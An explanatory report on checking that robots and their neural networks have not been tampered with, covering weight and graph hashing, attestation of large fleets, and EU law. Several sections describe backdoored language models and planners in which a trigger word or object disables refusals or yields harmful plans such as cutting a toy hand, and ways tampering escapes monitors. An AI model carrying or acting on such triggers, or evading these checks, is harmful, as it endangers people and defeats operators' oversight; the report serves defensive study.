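The comparison can show that a robot carries the neural networks its manufacturer released, but not that those networks behave well. In a conventional program, an inspector can look for the line that stops the robot when somebody steps in front of it. In a neural network, that behaviour may be spread over billions of weights, none of which means much on its own. An inspector can use a hash of the weights to detect any later change to them, but not to predict how the robot will respond to a child, a mirror or an unfamiliar tool.

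### Hashing a large network

The size of these networks is a manageable problem. A network with 7 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 14 GB. A computer that hashes 1 GB per second needs:

$$\frac{7 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes}}{10^9\ \text{bytes per second}} = 14\ \text{seconds}$$

A robot could compute this hash every time it starts. If it could read its storage at only 100 MB per second, the hash would take 140 seconds, and the operator might prefer to run it while the robot charges. Like any check of stored files, the hash would miss a change made only to the copy in working memory.

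### What a hash of the weights leaves out

A model also has a computation graph, which lists, in order, the operations the computer performs with the weights. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added operations to the graphs of two language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, without retraining them. When a secret phrase appeared in a request, the new operations switched off the model's refusal to answer harmful questions. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from zero to 62% on Phi-3 and 70% on Llama. Responses took only 1.2% longer, so users would be unlikely to notice.

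A checksum of the weights would have missed this change. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph, publishing the hashes of approved graphs, and regularly checking deployed graphs against those hashes. They did not test these defences, and their experiment did not involve robots.

A robot maker may also convert a graph to suit the robot's processor. This changes the hash, so the reference value has to come from the converted version. Conversion can alter behaviour too, so the maker should test the version it ships. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of one common optimisation tool in which nearly 30% of image-classification and similar networks changed in accuracy.

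Some newer language models keep part of what they have learned in large memory tables. The model uses the last few words to look up entries, and a further set of weights determines how much each entry affects the answer. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by changing 0.019% of its 176 billion weights. All the changed weights were in the part that connects the table to the rest of the model, so separate hashes of the main network and the table would both have matched the originals. Adding a trigger phrase raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.9% to 47.8% on one test set and from zero to 64% on another.

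Fogel and colleagues therefore built a verifier that uses a signed manifest. The manifest covers every file in an approved version of the model and ties any separately distributed table to that version. Before the model loads, the verifier rejects it if a file is missing, added or changed. In their test, it accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the altered one, identifying exactly the six groups of weights they had changed. Like other signed manifests, this one cannot show whether a model was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

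The text given to a robot's language model can affect its behaviour as much as the weights do. The model may receive standing instructions with every request, such as a rule never to hand anyone a knife blade-first. Deleting that rule changes the robot's behaviour but leaves the weights and graph intact, so the instructions belong in the baseline. So do the safety filters, which block dangerous commands, and the setting that turns them on.

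| Part of the model | What a change could do | Would a hash of the main weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Main weights | Change any learned behaviour | Yes |
| Computation graph | Add behaviour that a secret phrase sets off | No |
| Memory table and its connecting weights | Add behaviour that a secret phrase sets off | Only if they are in the same file |
| Small add-on module | Redirect the main network | No |
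| Standing instructions | Remove a rule or add a hidden one | No |
| Safety filter | Let dangerous commands through | No |

### Sampling a model with watermarks

Hashing 14 GB every few seconds would leave a robot little capacity for anything else. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead checks a few layers of a language model at a time. Each layer processes the output of the one before it. Before shipping the device, the manufacturer adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer's output contains a hidden signature, or watermark, when the layer is given certain secret inputs.

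A protected area of the device holds the keys for this test. By default, after every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) the model produces, the protected area picks several layers at random, copies them in and runs them on the secret inputs. If any bit of a signature is wrong, the device stops the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models, with 1 to 15 billion weights, on an ARM board with eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Every watermarked model passed the checks, and every model without the watermark failed. The checks made the models 8 to 9% slower on average. Running the whole model inside the protected area would have made them 473 to 626% slower.

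Because the check samples layers, it can miss a change. For a model with 36 layers, of which somebody has altered $t$, the chance that $r$ checks of four layers each all miss the alteration is:

$$P(\text{missed}) = \left(\frac{\binom{36-t}{4}}{\binom{36}{4}}\right)^{r}$$

According to Zhang and colleagues, one check misses four altered layers 61% of the time, but ten checks in a row miss them only 0.7% of the time. The same formula implies that a single altered layer would escape ten checks about 31% of the time.

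The watermark may also miss small changes inside a layer it checks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on layers they had retrained, and a layer with only a few altered weights might still produce the correct signature. Hashing the sampled layers inside the protected area would avoid this weakness, because changing even one weight changes the hash, but the researchers did not compare the two methods.

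Their design also relies on the operating system to report truthfully which parts of memory the model occupies. That is a serious limitation on a robot, since several of the attacks on Unitree's robots gave the intruder root access. The experiments measured text generation and did not include a robot.

### Measuring the power use of small models

An operator may be unable to hash a model because its supplier keeps the weights secret. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring the chip's power use, which doesn't require the supplier's help. While the model is known to be unmodified, the operator records the power use 500 times as the model processes the same input. One recording, filtered to remove noise, becomes the template. The others show how much an unmodified model's power use normally differs from the template.

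For a later check, the operator records several more runs with the same input. The Mann–Whitney U test then estimates how likely such recordings would be if the model had not changed. If that probability is below a threshold chosen by the operator, the check raises an alarm.

Paul and Zuzak ran four small models on an STM32F303RC microcontroller, for tasks such as recognising spoken commands and classifying small pictures. They altered each model in three ways, making 100 versions each time, and also ran 100 checks on each unaltered model. The totals for all four models are:

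| Runs recorded per check | Altered models detected | Unaltered models passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 568 of 1,200 | 195 of 400 |
| 5 | 1,200 of 1,200 | 400 of 400 |
| 10 | 1,200 of 1,200 | 400 of 400 |

With three recordings, the check did no better than tossing a coin. Paul and Zuzak explain that the statistical test needs at least five recordings to be valid. The improvement from 51% false alarms to none is still surprising, because they had set the alarm threshold so low that chance should almost never cause a false alarm. Another laboratory should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the perfect scores. Even if those scores are right, a check with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.7% could still pass 400 times in a row, and that rate would cause about 70 false alarms a day among 10,000 robots checked daily.

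In all 100 trials, the method detected a single altered bit in one of the models. But each device needs its own template, and the method cannot distinguish tampering from a failing component. It also assumes that the chip runs no other application at the same time. It might suit the small chip that listens for a robot's name, but the experiment gives no evidence about a computer running a 7-billion-weight network alongside ROS 2.

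### A backdoor that was there before release

None of these checks helps if the released version was already malicious, as at SolarWinds. Researchers at Binghamton University demonstrated the danger with a robot that uses a language model to plan its work, and presented the attack and a defence at IROS 2026, a robotics conference.

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, studied planners that use a large language model to turn a request such as "serve apple" into a list of actions. The model runs on a central server. Each robot has its own soft prompt, a short block of trained numbers that accompanies every request and adapts the model to that robot's work. The researchers hid a backdoor in the soft prompt and left the model unchanged. For Llama-2-7B, one of the models they used, the soft prompt has 64 positions of 4,096 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, that is about half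 a megabyte, compared with about 14 GB for the model.

In a laboratory demonstration, a robotic arm on a wheeled base received a request to serve an apple, ending in a made-up trigger word. The planner had it put the apple on a cutting board and pick up a toy knife, as it would for a normal request, but the last step of the plan was to cut a toy hand on the table. In tests with seven language models, trigger words produced the harmful plan at least 97.3% of the time. Without a trigger, the planners behaved safely at least 99.4% of the time.

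A comparison would reveal this backdoor only if an intruder replaced the soft prompt after delivery and the baseline covered soft prompts. If the person who trained the soft prompt added the backdoor, or a supplier provided poisoned training examples, every robot would match the baseline. A robot also cannot measure a model that runs on the central server, so the server would have to supply its own evidence.

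Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor too. In a simulated household, plans from the Llama-2-7B planner succeeded 68.8% of the time without the backdoor and 70.7% of the time with it. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. The triggers were two tokens long, and Llama-2's 32,000-token vocabulary allows about a billion pairs, so testing one pair per second would take 32 years. Faster searches exist, but Al Nahian and colleagues argue that many look for a single dominant trigger and would work less well against their attack, which they tried with up to 20 triggers. They left a formal study of defences to later work.

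The trigger can also be an object in the robot's view. In a demonstration reported in *TMT* (2026), a real robotic arm put a carrot in a pot when told to. When an eggplant was also in view, the arm responded to the same instruction by picking up a knife and moving it towards the middle of the workspace.

A backdoor can also come from simulated training data. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes attacks on world models, which generate such data for training robots. A network trained on the compromised data behaves normally until a particular object appears. The robot maker could then ship a backdoor even if nobody had tampered with its source code or build. Repeating the training with the same data would not remove the backdoor.

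### Judging plans instead of files

The Binghamton group's defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate language model to check the robot's planned actions. The system first discards objects irrelevant to the plan. The model then evaluates one action at a time, using the earlier actions and the current state of the remaining objects. If it classifies the action as safe, the system updates the objects' state and moves on to the next action. Otherwise, the robot stops.

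Keeping track of objects matters because harmless-looking actions can add up to a harmful plan. Throwing away a cardboard box is usually fine, but not if the robot put somebody's medicine in it five steps earlier.

To test the judge, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 plans for household tasks from a simulator and created harmful versions of them. They wrote 91 harmful sequences, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on, and inserted them into the ordinary plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless actions separated the harmful ones. The researchers compared PROTEA's step-by-step method with simply showing the judge the whole plan at once. For three of the six language models they tried as judges, the results were:

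| Judge | Method | Harmful plans caught | Flagged plans that were really harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole plan | 94.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Step by step | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Whole plan | 85.5% | 96.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Step by step | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | Whole plan | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Grok-3-mini | Step by step | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these judges, the step-by-step method caught no more attacks and caused more false alarms. For example, they flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, or for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. The other three judges missed many more harmful plans when given the whole plan at once (Phi-4 caught only 50.7%), and the step-by-step method improved their results considerably.

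False alarms would be a serious problem in a home, where nearly every plan is harmless. If the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini would have flagged about 7% of the harmless ones when judging whole plans and about 43% when judging step by step. A robot that makes 20 harmless plans a day would then stop wrongly once or twice a day with the simpler whole-plan method and eight or nine times with the step-by-step method. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Popular Science quotes Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, as calling PROTEA "reasonably accurate".

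PROTEA assumes that the judge is trustworthy and has an accurate description of the robot's surroundings. The judge therefore needs its own entry in the baseline, and false camera data could mislead it. The test also used harmful plans that researchers had inserted, not plans from a planner with a backdoor, so the results do not show how many of the MuTRAP attacks the judge would catch.

Many robots have no written plan to judge, because one network turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) proposes a defence called Bera for such networks. Bera looks for parts of the image that attract abnormal attention inside the network and replaces them with a reconstruction that omits the suspected trigger. The researchers report that it worked on several real robots without retraining the network. Bera can make a backdoor harmless, but the robot's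 files would still match the baseline, so the auditor would not learn that the backdoor existed.

### Robots that go on learning

A robot that keeps learning after delivery changes its own weights, so their hash soon stops matching the factory's. Suppose 1,000 warehouse robots start with identical networks and each practises every night on the shelves it serves. After the first night, the robots may have 1,000 different hashes, none matching the factory's, even though nobody has tampered with them.

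The auditor cannot solve this by allowing small changes. A hash does not show how large a change is, and even a small change can be harmful. Changing 0.019% of the weights was enough to put a backdoor in Qwen. The other methods have the same difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues retrained every layer of a model, every layer failed the watermark check. Michscan would need a new template after each night's practice.

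A manufacturer could sign every update. Each robot would send its new weights to a server, which would record their hash, the hash of the previous version and the data used for training, and sign the record. The verifier would accept only the latest signed version for that robot. If 1,000 robots each sent a full 14 GB network every night, the uploads would total 14 terabytes a night. The verifier could detect a change that bypassed the server, but not harmful behaviour learned in training, such as a backdoor learned from data that an intruder had planted.

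Intruders can also hide tampering among regular updates. Fogel and colleagues point out that if a system refreshes its memory tables automatically, somebody with access to that process could replace a table without setting off an alert. Other parts of the model have the same weakness if the operator accepts whatever the learning process produces.

A robot is easier to check if learning changes only a small module. The manufacturer freezes the main network and lets the robot change only an add-on, such as a soft prompt. The verifier can then check the main network against one factory hash and keep a separate record for each robot's module. With modules of half a megabyte, the nightly upload from 1,000 robots would shrink to about 500 MB. A technician could also undo unwanted learning by restoring an earlier version of the module.

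Although confinement leaves an auditor with less to examine, it does not reduce the harm that the module can do. The soft prompt in MuTRAP was small enough to attach to an email, but it could still turn a request for an apple into an attack on a hand. To limit the harm, the manufacturer could put a conventional program between the network and the motors to enforce limits on speed, force and working area. That program does not learn, so its hash can stay in the baseline.

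Testing behaviour can catch harmful changes whatever their cause. Before a robot uses a new module, the operator could test the module on a fixed set of tasks in simulation. If it completes 3,000 independent trials without a dangerous mistake, the operator can be about 95% confident that the rate of such mistakes is below 0.1% in similar conditions. However, the trials would probably not include the trigger for any harmful behaviour that an intruder had hidden in the module.

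Scores on individual tasks are also hard to interpret. In the simulated household, on requests without a trigger, the Llama-2-7B planner with the backdoor succeeded less often than the clean one at reading a book (69.9% against 91.4%) but far more often at watching television (50.8% against 4.7%). Ordinary learning might cause similar differences, so an auditor could not treat a changed score as a sign of tampering.

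The next table compares the three approaches. The entries are inferences from how each one works, not results from robots that learned after delivery.

| Approach | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign every update | A change that bypassed the approved process | A backdoor learned through that process | Uploading and recording each robot's updates |
| Confine changes to a small module | Any change to the frozen network | A harmful module | The robot may learn less |
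| Test behaviour | Mistakes that appear in the tests | Behaviour that needs an untested trigger | Repeating the tests after each update |

A manufacturer can combine all three by freezing the main network, testing each new module and signing only those that pass. It should also keep the old modules and the data that trained them. If robot 7 starts dropping boxes in June, a technician can run its May and June modules on the same recorded camera images to find out whether the change came from what the robot learned or from a worn gripper.

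## How can thousands of robots be checked?

An operator can check thousands of robots by having each one measure its own software and send a signed report to a central verifier. The robots can all measure at once, so measuring 10,000 takes about as long as measuring one. Robots that cannot reach the verifier directly can send their results through other robots, which combine them along the way. Engineers call this collective attestation. Researchers have simulated it with up to a million devices, but their hardware tests used circuit boards, not fleets of robots.

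### Costs that grow with the fleet

Suppose each robot takes 20 seconds to measure itself and sends a 50 kB report, which the verifier checks in 10 milliseconds. The fleet has three models, each with 20 reference values shared by all robots of that model, and every robot also has 12 calibration values of its own. One robot in 1,000 fails the check, and a technician spends half an hour on each failure.

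| Cost | One robot | 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | 20 seconds | 20 seconds, if all measure at once |
| Communication | 50 kB | 500 MB |
| Verifier's work | 10 milliseconds | 100 seconds |
| Baseline | 20 shared values and 12 individual ones | 60 shared values and 120,000 individual ones |
| Following up failures | Half an hour if it fails | 5 hours |

Most of the cost here is technicians' time and keeping 120,000 calibration values up to date, with little spent on computing. Collective attestation reduces only the communication and the verifier's work, so it would save little in a warehouse with good Wi-Fi. It could help where robots can reach only their neighbours, as they might in a mine or a field.

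The verifier's load depends mostly on how often it checks each robot. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Keylime, the attestation system for servers, requests a report every two seconds by default. At that rate, 10,000 robots would send 5,000 reports, totaling 250 MB, every second. *ESAU* instead suggests an interval of 30 minutes to an hour. With hourly reports, the verifier would receive about three a second.

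Between hourly reports, each device in the scheme checks its own TPM registers every two to five seconds and alerts the verifier if they have changed. The hourly reports are still necessary because an intruder with root access might stop the program that does these checks.

The security chips (TPMs) would be a minor expense, far less than the cost of installing them in robots already in use. Hsu and colleagues give a price of 0.20 to 0.80 US dollars per TPM for an order of 4,000, so chips for the main computers of 10,000 robots would cost at most 8,000 dollars.

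### Combining results in a tree

Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, in *SEDA* (2015), proposed what they believed was the first attestation scheme for large groups of devices. They assumed that each device can communicate only with its neighbours. Before deployment, the operator gives every device a signing key and a certificate containing the correct hash of its software. Devices that become neighbours exchange certificates and agree on a shared key. A check of a robot fleet would then go as follows:

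1. The verifier sends a random number to any one robot, the initiator.
2. The initiator sends a session number to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. Each robot treats the first neighbour that sends it the number as its parent, so the fleet forms a tree.
3. Each robot measures its software and sends the result to its parent, which compares it with the hash in the robot's certificate.
4. Each parent adds up the results from its children and passes two totals to its own parent.
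5. The initiator signs the final totals, together with its own measurement, and sends them to the verifier.

The totals are the number of robots that passed and the number that took part. If $b_c$ is 1 when child $c$ has the correct software and 0 otherwise, a parent calculates:

$$\text{passed} = \sum_c (b_c + \text{passed}_c) \qquad \text{took part} = \sum_c (1 + \text{took part}_c)$$

Neither total includes the parent. The session number stops a robot with several neighbours from being counted twice. The verifier knows the fleet's size, $s$, and accepts the fleet only if both totals equal $s-1$ and the initiator's own software is correct.

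If each parent has two children, 10,000 robots fit into a tree with 13 levels below the initiator. The initiator and the first 12 levels hold 8,191 robots, and the last level holds the remaining 1,809. Suppose that somebody has altered two robots and that a third, at the bottom of the tree, has a flat battery. The initiator should report that 9,998 other robots took part and 9,996 of them passed. The verifier can work out that two robots have the wrong software and one is missing, but not which ones.

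The time a check takes depends on the number of levels in the tree because robots on the same level work in parallel. Asokan and colleagues give timings for two chip designs. For the slower design, SMART at 8 MHz, the timings along one path from the bottom of this tree to the top add up to about 65 seconds, of which the initiator's signature takes 57. On the faster design, TrustLite at 24 MHz, the whole check would take about one second, including 20 milliseconds for each message. Doubling the fleet to 20,000 robots would add only one level.

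Asokan and colleagues simulated 10 to 1,000,000 devices. When the devices were arranged in a tree, checking time grew with the logarithm of their number, as in the example. In a chain, where each device passes results to the next, it grew in proportion to their number. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the simulations assumed slow processors and neither chip design was on sale at the time.

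More recently, Hsu and colleagues simulated 100,000 devices using timings from a Raspberry Pi 4 with a TPM. The check took 3.2 seconds when the devices were arranged in a tree with two children per device, and 1.7 seconds with eight. SEDA was faster in the same simulation because it does not use the TPM, which is slow. They also report 5.3 seconds for a single path only five levels deep. This is hard to reconcile with 3.2 seconds for the two-child tree, which needs 17 levels to hold 100,000 devices.

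A tree also depends heavily on the robots near the top. If a robot directly below the initiator loses its connection during the check, the initiator may never receive the results from about half the fleet.

### How 40 protocols compare

*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews SEDA and 39 other protocols. By its classification, 34 of the 40 measure only program memory, so they would miss a change to a speed limit that a controller stores as data. Only SADAN also examines the order in which instructions run.

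The protocols differ in who compares a measurement with its reference value:

| Who makes the comparison | Example | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A central verifier | LISA-α | The verifier, whose failure stops every check |
| The robot itself | SIMPLE+ | Protected code on each robot |
| A neighbouring robot | US-AID | Protected code on the neighbour |
| A randomly chosen jury of robots | SADAN | That enough jurors are honest |
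| A program on a blockchain | SCRAPS | The manufacturer's data, which the program consults |

(Ahmadi and colleagues list SEDA among the protocols in which a device judges itself, but in SEDA's published steps the parent makes the comparison.)

This choice affects how much work it takes to keep the baseline current. With a central verifier, the operator adds the hash of a new release in one place. If every robot stores the list of permitted hashes, the operator has to update 10,000 lists securely. In SEDA, a robot with new software sends a new certificate to each of its neighbours.

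Seven of the protocols give one result for the whole fleet, 30 identify individual units, and three let the operator choose. Naming every failed unit makes the messages longer, but a technician needs to know which robot to examine. CoRA, one of the three, first returns a single result and lists individual devices only if that result is a failure. FADIA, also one of the three, can report by group. If an operator divides 10,000 robots into 100 equal groups and one robot is altered, the report narrows the search to 100 robots.

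Many protocols also require the connections between robots to stay the same during the check. In the 65 seconds that SEDA might take on slow controllers, a robot moving at 2 metres per second could travel 130 metres and lose contact with its parent. Asokan and colleagues suggest forwarding the robot's messages through other robots, which would increase traffic. Ahmadi and colleagues classify 13 of the protocols as suitable for networks that change unpredictably during the check.

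Malware can also escape detection by moving between robots. Suppose measuring the fleet takes five minutes, with robot 12 measuring itself at 10:00 and robot 6,000 at 10:05. If malware moved from robot 6,000 to robot 12 at 10:02 and erased itself from robot 6,000, both measurements would miss it. Every robot would pass, although the fleet was never entirely clean. Only five of the 40 protocols aim to establish the state of all the devices at the same moment, because this requires closely synchronized clocks or special hardware.

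Most of the protocols' designers support their security claims with informal arguments or proof outlines. Ahmadi and colleagues went further with SIMPLE+, in which each device contributes one bit to a list of results. They used Tamarin, a program that checks mathematical models of protocols for possible attacks, to confirm that any device SIMPLE+ reports as healthy had the correct software at some point during the check.

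SIMPLE+ can report an untouched device as unhealthy, for example if the device's answer never arrives. The proof covers only two devices and at most two rounds of checking, and it assumes that nobody has extracted a key from either device. It is useful evidence about the design, but it does not cover a fleet of 10,000 robots.

### Fleets that move or have no central verifier

SANA, a protocol from 2016, gives each device its own signing key. Other devices, even untrusted ones, can combine the signatures into one. Anyone can then verify the combined signature and learn which devices failed the check. However, the signatures require a lot of computation for small processors.

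Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *PADS*, designed a cheaper method for devices that keep moving. Every device measures itself at the same unpredictable time and compares the result with its own list of permitted hashes. It then keeps a record of the whole fleet, with two bits per device: 10 for healthy, 00 for compromised and 11 for unknown. At first it knows only its own state. Neighbours repeatedly broadcast their records and combine them with a bitwise AND, which keeps a 1 only where both records have one:

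$$11 \wedge 10 = 10 \qquad 11 \wedge 00 = 00$$

Any definite answer about a device replaces "unknown", and the results spread as the devices move. The verifier can ask any healthy device for the results, without needing a tree-shaped network or a permanent connection. For 10,000 robots, each broadcast would contain about 2.5 kB, which would take about 20 messages on the low-power radio that Ambrosin and colleagues simulated.

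In the PADS simulation of 8,196 devices moving at random, it took less than 70 seconds for 95% of the devices to obtain the state of at least 95% of those within reach. A device with only 95% coverage would still lack information about roughly 400 others. The operator can wait longer for a more complete answer. On fixed trees, PADS was also faster than SANA, mainly because it used simpler cryptography.

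*SADAN* (Abera, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) uses no central verifier. Its example is a network of cars from different manufacturers that do not trust one another. A car that receives suspicious position data accuses the sender and passes on the evidence. The network chooses a jury at random, and the jurors examine the evidence separately and vote. If they find the accusation false, they examine the accuser next, which discourages a compromised car from accusing honest ones.

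The evidence comes from DIAT, the method that traces how a vehicle's software produced its data. With 22 jurors, the vote is reliable as long as no more than seven are compromised. If an intruder controls 10% of a large fleet, the chance of drawing more than seven compromised jurors is less than 0.1%. The chance rises to nearly 6% if the intruder controls 20%. Requiring a larger majority makes a wrong verdict less likely, but more juries then fail to agree and the network has to choose new ones.

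In a simulation of 100,000 vehicles, SADAN took 11 seconds to settle an accusation, or 18.6 seconds if the accusation was false. But SADAN examines a vehicle only after another has accused it, so an intruder who quietly recorded video through a robot's camera might never be accused. Abera and colleagues suggest adding regular checks between neighbours.

### Simulated fleets and real hardware

The largest numbers all come from simulations:

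| Work | Devices | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA, 2015 | 10 to 1,000,000 | Time grows slowly in trees | Simulation with timings for two chip designs |
| PADS, 2018 | Up to 8,196 moving devices | Less than 70 seconds for 95% coverage | Simulation with timings from earlier papers |
| SADAN, 2019 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 11 seconds for the largest network | Simulation with timings from one Intel processor and from DIAT |
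| SIMPLE+, analysed in 2024 | 2 | A "healthy" result is reliable | Proof about a mathematical model |
| ESAU, 2026 | 100,000 | 1.7 to 3.2 seconds | Simulation with timings from a Raspberry Pi 4 |

A simulation includes problems such as a robot driving behind a steel shelf that blocks its radio only if somebody programs them in. In SADAN's simulation, for instance, the vehicles had fixed places in a square grid, and every link had a delay of 5 milliseconds.

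The hardware Ahmadi and colleagues list for the 40 protocols includes Raspberry Pi, Arduino and ESP32 boards, but no complete robots. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) suggests PADS for drone swarms whose members move around a lot, but does not test it. None of these works reports a check of a working robot fleet or gives fleet-wide figures from a robot maker, though a maker may have published such figures elsewhere.

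### Robots that do not answer

A robot that does not respond to a check may have a flat battery, or an intruder may have stopped it from answering. Asokan and colleagues treat both as compromised, because in their view the device is not working correctly in either case. This rule is safe for deciding whether to give a robot work, but it is a poor reason to call a security team, since the robot may only need charging.

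It also makes a single answer for the whole fleet nearly useless. Suppose each robot has a 0.1% chance of being out of reach during a check, independently of the others. The chance that all 10,000 answer is:

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

An untampered fleet would pass about once in 22,000 checks.

PADS avoids this by reporting silent devices as "unknown". Ambrosin and colleagues warn that an intruder could exploit this label by keeping a compromised device away from the others whenever a check is due. Operators therefore need a time limit after which they inspect any device still reported as "unknown".

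The limit can depend on what else the operator knows. If a robot reported 4% battery at 10:00 and fell silent at 10:10, a technician might first look for it with a charger. But altered software could have faked the low reading, so the robot should pass a check before it returns to work. If it can store authenticated measurements, as in ERASMUS, it should also send those it took while out of reach. A gap in them might mean only that the power was off, but the operator would know how long the robot's software went unrecorded.

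A network fault can stop many robots from responding at once. If 400 robots stop responding together and all use the same Wi-Fi access point, a technician should check the access point first. A single robot that stops responding while those around it still respond is more suspicious.

### Captured robots and stolen keys

Most collective protocols protect against altered software but not against someone who opens a robot and extracts its keys. How far the damage spreads depends on which other devices use those keys.

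| Protocol | Keys | What an intruder can do with one robot's keys |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE+ | Two keys shared by all devices | Impersonate the whole fleet |
| PADS, as simulated | One key shared by all devices | Send false results about any device |
| SEDA | A separate key for each pair of neighbours | Forge results for that robot and all those below it in the tree |
| SANA | A separate signing key for each device | Forge results for that robot only |

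In PADS, an attacker with a stolen key could also sabotage the check. Combining 00, the code for a compromised robot, with any code gives 00, so one forged record could mark thousands of healthy robots as compromised. Ambrosin and colleagues mention separate keys as an alternative, but a small processor can take a thousand times longer to compute a signature than a checksum with a shared key.

In SEDA, a captured robot is more dangerous the higher it is in the tree. In the binary tree of 10,000 robots, the average robot has only about 11 others below it, but one directly below the initiator has thousands. The verifier can choose a different initiator each time, so a captured robot does not stay near the top. Asokan and colleagues also propose that each robot's parent and grandparent both check its results. An intruder would then have to capture two neighbouring robots to forge the results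 of others.

Another defence is to detect the capture itself. Extracting a robot's keys usually takes it out of service for a while, so neighbouring robots can exchange regular signals, called heartbeats, and report any robot that misses them for too long. If, for example, an intruder needs at least 30 minutes to open a robot and copy its keys, the fleet could exclude any robot after 20 minutes without a heartbeat and readmit it only once a technician has inspected it.

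Treating an absent robot as compromised is awkward because robots are often absent for good reasons, such as repairs or a dead battery. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, a single lost heartbeat can make a healthy device look compromised. In tree networks, the number of messages can also grow with the square of the fleet's size, so ten times as many robots could send 100 times as many messages. SCAPI instead regularly replaces the keys that devices need for attestation. A robot that is away during a replacement cannot take part again until somebody readmits it.

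Neither method would detect an intruder who recovered a key from a working robot by measuring its power use or radio emissions. Few of the 40 protocols address this kind of attack, which usually requires equipment on or very near the robot.

### Checking a random sample

Some checks, such as copying a robot's storage with other equipment, take too long to do on all 10,000 robots, so an operator can check a random sample instead.

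Suppose $k$ of $N$ robots are compromised and the operator checks $n$ of them, chosen at random without repeats. If the check always recognises a compromised robot, the chance of finding at least one is:

$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

For a fleet of 10,000, a 95% chance requires:

| Compromised robots | Robots to check |
|---|---|
| 100 (1% of the fleet) | About 300 |
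| 10 | About 2,600 |
| 2 | About 7,800 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Sampling therefore works well for finding widespread tampering, such as an infection that spreads from robot to robot, but poorly for finding a single robot that an intruder has targeted. A check that misses some compromised robots needs a larger sample. If it detects only 80% of the compromised robots it examines, checking 300 robots would find at least one of the 100 compromised ones about 91% of the time.

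Asokan and colleagues propose checking only a sample of the devices in very large groups. They calculate that in a group of more than 100,000 devices, checking about 9% is enough to estimate the share of compromised devices at a 95% confidence level with a confidence interval of 1%. A clean sample does not make it 95% certain that the whole fleet is clean, since a 9% sample would miss a single altered device 91% of the time.

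The operator can also choose robots that seem more likely to have a problem. WISE, another of the 40 protocols, chooses devices based on their characteristics and the results of earlier checks. A robot that has just returned from a customer's site might be a better choice than one that has never left the warehouse. But an intruder who knows the criteria can pick a robot that does not meet them, so some choices should stay random.

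Repeated samples eventually reach most of the fleet. If the operator checks 300 random robots a day, an altered robot has a 3% chance of being checked each day, and it takes 99 days to reach a 95% chance of finding it. Checking the fleet in a shuffled order, without repeats, would reach every robot within 34 days. But an intruder who saw a technician check a robot would know they could safely alter that robot for weeks afterwards.

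An operator can combine the two methods by checking 240 robots a day in shuffled order and 60 at random. This would cover the fleet in 42 days, and a robot checked yesterday would still have a 0.6% chance of being checked again today.

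## What do laws and existing inspection schemes require?

European Union law will soon require robot makers to build machines that identify their safety software and collect evidence of changes to it. It does not require anyone to compare the software on robots in use with what the factory shipped. US election officials and casino regulators already make such comparisons on other machines, and some of their checks have failed in ways that checks on robots could too.

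### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, including most factory and warehouse robots. It excludes cars, machines specially designed for police or military use, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and many household appliances, so a robot vacuum cleaner would normally come under other rules.

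The requirements closest to a software comparison are in Annex III, section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption". The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What the maker has to build | Example on a warehouse robot | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting another device does not create a hazard | A phone connected over Bluetooth cannot start the wheels | How the maker prevents it |
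| Software and data critical to safety are labelled as such and adequately protected | The speed limit and the program that enforces it | What counts as adequate |
| The robot identifies the software it needs to operate safely, and can provide this information at any time | A screen lists the safety controller's software as version 1.7 | Whether the robot has to give a hash |
| The robot collects evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to its software or settings | An entry shows that the speed limit changed on 3 March | Where the entry is stored and who can read it |

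A version number seems to satisfy the third requirement, although an auditor would still need a hash. The fourth requirement is more useful, but only if an intruder cannot delete the evidence. An intruder could delete it from an ordinary log.

Section 1.2.1 requires a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must cover the five years after each upload. It could help explain a mismatch, for example by showing that a technician installed new software the previous night. However, the European Union limits the log's purpose to proving the machine's conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This clause doesn't give a warehouse owner the right to see the log, although a maker could choose to share it.

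For robots that keep learning, the same section requires control systems that keep the robot within its defined task and movement space. The robot must also record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the maker must ensure that the data remain available for a year. A conventional program between the network and the motors would help keep the robot within its defined limits.

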